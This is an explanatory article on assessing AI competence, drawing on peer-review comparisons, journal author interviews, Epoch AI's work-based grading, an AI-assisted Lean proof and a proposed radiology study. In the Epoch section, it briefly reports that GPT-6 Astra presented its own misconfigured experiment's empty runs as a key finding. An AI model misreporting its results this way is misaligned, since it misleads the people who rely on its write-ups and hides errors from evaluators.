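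An AI judge may favor AI-written prose for its style. To test this, the researchers had Claude rewrite all the human reviews in its own style while keeping their arguments. According to 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, the rewritten reviews won no comparisons, and their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87 out of 10. The AI reviews also won all 44 comparisons between reviews of similar length.

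Wording and length therefore explain little of the gap, at least for this judge, and thoroughness probably explains more. Many human reviewers did not mention a paper's figures and tables, and their reviews averaged 2.95 out of 10 on that topic, compared with 7.57 for Claude's. Web access also helped, raising the share of comparisons that Claude's reviews won on their use of earlier research from 62% to 100%.

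Three former journal editors also compared ten pairs of reviews and preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, notes that they did not know one review in each pair came from an AI, so they had no reason to look for signs of AI writing. But they had not read the papers, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). The editors could therefore judge whether a criticism seemed useful, but often not whether it was true.

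新智元 reports that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 87% of the time but with each other only 80% of the time. This doesn't show that they had more in common with the AI judge than with their peers, as the report suggests, because GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in nearly every pair. Its agreement with the editors just reflects their own preference for the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. The 80% also implies that the editors judged the same pairs, in which case their 30 judgements cover only ten papers.

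#### Checking the reviews against the papers

The best evidence of competence is a separate check of the reviews' accuracy. King and Worthington divided the human reviews and the matched AI reviews into individual claims about the papers, such as a complaint about missing robustness tests. A model then compared each claim with the paper, with no indication of whether the claim came from a human or an AI. A claim counted as wrong only if the paper contained evidence against it.

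| | Checks that found a wrong claim | Reviews with at least one wrong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 152 of 956 (15.9%) | 64.2% |
| AI reviews without web access | 57 of 1,039 (5.5%) | 37.1% |

The researchers also tested the checking model on 258 true sentences and 258 false ones, each false sentence made by changing a few words of a true one. The model flagged every false sentence and none of the true ones. People re-examined 90 of its verdicts and disagreed with three, in which the model had wrongly faulted Claude.

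Such reversed sentences are probably easier to catch than a subtle misreading. The error rate also doesn't count problems that a reviewer overlooked, so a reviewer who made only safe, obvious remarks would have a very low error rate. Claude's reviews don't seem to have won by making only such remarks, because GPT-5.5 preferred them in every comparison of how well the reviews identified a paper's weaknesses.

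King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers or test whether AI should help decide what a journal publishes. They say more evidence is needed to extend the results beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences. They disclosed a conflict of interest because they helped create and run rapidPeer, though the results do not reflect well on its reviewers.

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports further objections from other researchers. Nearly all the papers were quantitative, the editors may not have been experts on the papers' topics, and a language model had generated the categories GPT-5.5 used to compare the reviews. The last two objections do not affect the count of wrong claims, which relied on neither the editors nor the categories.

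Other comparisons have been less one-sided. Dolan describes a study of 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Dolan also describes a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal in which editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The developers of CMU Paper Reviewer, an AI system from Carnegie Mellon University, had scientists judge every point in a set of reviews. GPT-5.2, an older model than those in the Harvard study, matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers.

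### Questioning the authors

In August 2026, Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), questioned authors about their submissions. Shah informally picked ten papers facing desk rejection (rejection without being sent to reviewers) and invited their authors to discuss them.

TMLR's one-sentence summary of Shah's post, *Asking Authors About Their Own Papers*, is that most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, gives the full counts:

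| What happened | Papers |
|---|---|
| The authors withdrew, declined or missed the meeting | 3 |
| They answered every question | 1 |
| They explained the main ideas but struggled with technical details | 3 |
| They could not answer basic questions | 3 |

The basic questions were about the problem the paper addressed, its notation and its claimed results. One author could not find where the paper supported several key results claimed in the abstract. Two authors who had struggled with basic questions later emailed answers. Pangram, the detector that did best in Jabarian and Imas's test, classified both emails as entirely AI-written.

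All ten papers were rejected, including the one whose author had answered everything. Shah had found a serious mistake in one of that paper's main results, which the author acknowledged, and the journal invited a corrected version. Someone can therefore understand a paper thoroughly and still get it wrong, while a person who cannot explain a paper may have signed correct work by an AI. The interviews measured the competence of the people who signed the papers. Assessing the model's competence requires questioning the model or checking the paper.

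Shah also interviewed only authors whose papers already looked weak, so it is hard to say how unusual they were. Authors with strong papers might also have stumbled over some details. The interviews took 20 to 25 hours for eight papers, too long for a journal that receives many submissions.

Shah and three colleagues have since developed greCAPTCHA, an automated interview in which a paper's author answers machine-written questions about the paper under supervision. TMLR's editors announced in *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) that they would require the interview for some submissions before full review, starting in January 2027.

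机器之心 reports that 31 researchers tried the system, each answering questions about one of their own papers and about an unfamiliar one. If one result of each kind were picked at random, the score on the researcher's own paper would be higher 90% of the time. The multiple-choice questions barely helped, because participants could search the paper for the answers. Much better results came from open questions, such as why the authors had made a choice that the paper did not explain, or under what conditions the method would fail. One participant had an AI explain the whole unfamiliar paper beforehand but scored only 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own.

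Even at its best, the system was wrong about 20% of the time, so a journal that relied on it alone would turn away many genuine authors. Some participants complained that the marking was rigid, and others pointed out that a co-author may have done the part they were asked about. The trial tested only people, and a model might answer such questions well without being able to do the research, so interpreting a model's score would require a separate trial.

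### Carrying out the ideas

The physicists who judged research plans rated the AI plans as highly as the human ones, but nobody carried the plans out. Si and colleagues tested research ideas by having researchers carry them out. In an earlier study, experts who didn't know the source of each idea had judged the AI's ideas more novel than those of human experts. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the team randomly assigned 43 expert researchers to carry out ideas from either people or a language model. Reviewers then scored the completed projects.

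*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores changed between the idea and the finished project:

| | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone ran an experiment, reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be more effective, giving them an average score of 6.00, against 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards, the AI's ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. The human lead was not statistically significant, so the experiment shows that the AI's advantage disappeared but not that the human ideas were better.

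Reviewers have to guess whether an idea will work until the project is finished and they can see the results. They apparently guessed more optimistically about the AI's ideas. The physicists may have made the same mistake with the AI plans, although those came from newer models, and models have improved a great deal since 2025.

Even a finished project can be weaker than its paper suggests. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out research themselves, concludes that an automated reviewer's verdict on the systems' papers "cannot be trusted in isolation". When reviewers could also examine the artifacts behind a paper, such as its code, the study found three kinds of failure.

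### Marking AI work like an employee's

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests models on tasks from its own work, including planning research projects and designing graphics. Its staff mark the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that each task has a list of requirements and that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. In October 2026, the best models met 65% of the requirements on average.

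That does not mean AI could do 65% of the work, because the requirements a model meets may be the easy ones. If an employee had submitted any of these pieces of work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models but set the limit on response length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up could easily have missed the mistake and found the surprising result interesting, but an evaluator who checks the experiment's setup can see that the result is an error.

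Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on these tasks, which Epoch graded by hand, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. Grading real work can therefore reveal a large difference between models that standard benchmarks do not show.

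The finding that no model met the standard is less discouraging than it sounds. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because an earlier version of Fable usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators drop each task once AI can do it, models will keep failing the remaining tasks, however good they become. The tasks also come from a single organisation, and others may not share its taste in, for example, charts.

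### A proof that nobody took for human work

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is one of the clearest demonstrations of AI competence so far, and it did not depend on anyone mistaking the AI's work for a person's.

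The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take a person more than six months. If researchers included the proof in an authorship study, every judge would label it "machine", and the deception rate would be zero.

The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof a day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed it with computer checks, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People had to confirm that the checked statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof did not rely on unproved assumptions, but they could do this without reading all 17 million lines. A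 gap in the argument would fail the computer's check however elegant the style.

The proof alone does not show how much of the work was Claude's. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One proof also can't show how often Claude would succeed on other hard problems. This matters less in mathematics, because the computer rejects failed attempts. A hospital has no comparable way to filter out a model's wrong reports.

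### A study that could separate the explanations

If radiologists label 60% of a model's reports and 60% of their colleagues' reports as human, the model may be competent, it may have imitated a radiologist's style, or the protocol may have been too weak to reveal a difference. A different study design could show which explanation is right, but a larger study of the same kind would not.

The researchers choose 40 patients whose diagnoses were later confirmed by tests or operations. A radiologist and the model each write a report on every patient using only the scan. Nobody gives the model the findings, edits its reports or picks the best of several drafts.

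The researchers then make four versions of every report:

| | Human style | Machine style |
|---|---|---|
| Correct content | No serious errors | No serious errors |
| Flawed content | One planted error | One planted error |

To make the test reports, the researchers correct any serious errors in a copy of the report, then plant an error in half of the versions. The error must be detectable from the scan, such as a kidney stone reported on the wrong side. An experienced radiologist rewrites machine reports in a human style, a language model rewrites human reports in a machine style, and another person checks that the facts have not changed.

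Each patient now has eight versions, four based on the radiologist's report and four on the model's. The researchers recruit 24 specialists as judges, and each reads five versions of each kind. Judges read only one version per patient, so nobody can compare two versions of the same report.

#### Quality first, then authorship

The judges first assess the quality of the reports. Using the scans, they list any errors and say whether they would sign each report. Nobody has mentioned AI yet, so a judge's remark that a report sounds like a chatbot counts as unprompted detection.

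After this stage, the researchers tell the judges that a machine wrote some of the original reports. Half of the judges, chosen at random, practise on other reports and learn the right answer after each one, as Milička's participants did. This training comes after the quality ratings so that it doesn't make the judges think about AI while rating. All 24 judges then label their 40 reports as written by a human or a machine.

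The researchers calculate d-prime using only correct reports in their original style, because a machine's report rewritten by a radiologist has no single author. The other versions show how much the judges' labels depend on style and content.

Meanwhile, other radiologists check the model's unedited reports and reports written by people against the scans and confirmed diagnoses. They need more than 40 reports, perhaps 200 of each kind, because if 5% of reports have a serious mistake, a set of 40 would include only about two of them.

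The table shows what each explanation predicts. The numbers are invented, but researchers should look for differences like those between the columns.

| Result | Competence | Imitated style | Weak protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited machine reports with a serious error (radiologists: 5%) | 5% | 20% | 5% or 20% |
| Planted errors that judges catch in reports in a human style | 70% | 25% | 25% |
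| Planted errors that judges catch in reports in a machine style | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| d-prime of untrained judges | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| d-prime of trained judges | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Under all three explanations, untrained judges would identify authorship with close to chance accuracy. An ordinary study measures only that accuracy, so its results can't be used to distinguish between the explanations.

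If competence explains the original result, the model should make about as few serious errors as radiologists do, and the judges should catch most of the planted errors in either style. The judges would then probably have noticed if the model's own reports had been bad.

If imitated style explains the deception rate, the model makes more mistakes than radiologists do, and judges overlook errors more often in reports that sound like a colleague's. Each judge reads ten flawed reports in each style, which gives 240 chances per style to catch an error. Even if each judge's answers are somewhat correlated, the margin of error on each percentage would be about nine points, small enough to distinguish 25% from 50%. The margin would be larger if some errors were much easier to spot than others.

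A weak protocol could fail to reveal whether a model is good or bad. Here, the judges miss most errors in both styles, perhaps because they are hurried, so their failure to find fault with the model's reports is weak evidence that the reports are sound. With some practice, the judges also become much better at recognising machine reports, which suggests that the original readers did not know what to look for.

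Real results may combine these patterns. If the model made serious errors in only 5% of its reports, but trained judges could tell its reports from human ones with a d-prime of 1.5, it would be competent and easy to recognise. The original deception rate would then have come from readers' unfamiliarity with machine writing. A hospital that only wants to know whether the model is accurate enough to use could skip the authorship labels and check the reports against the scans.
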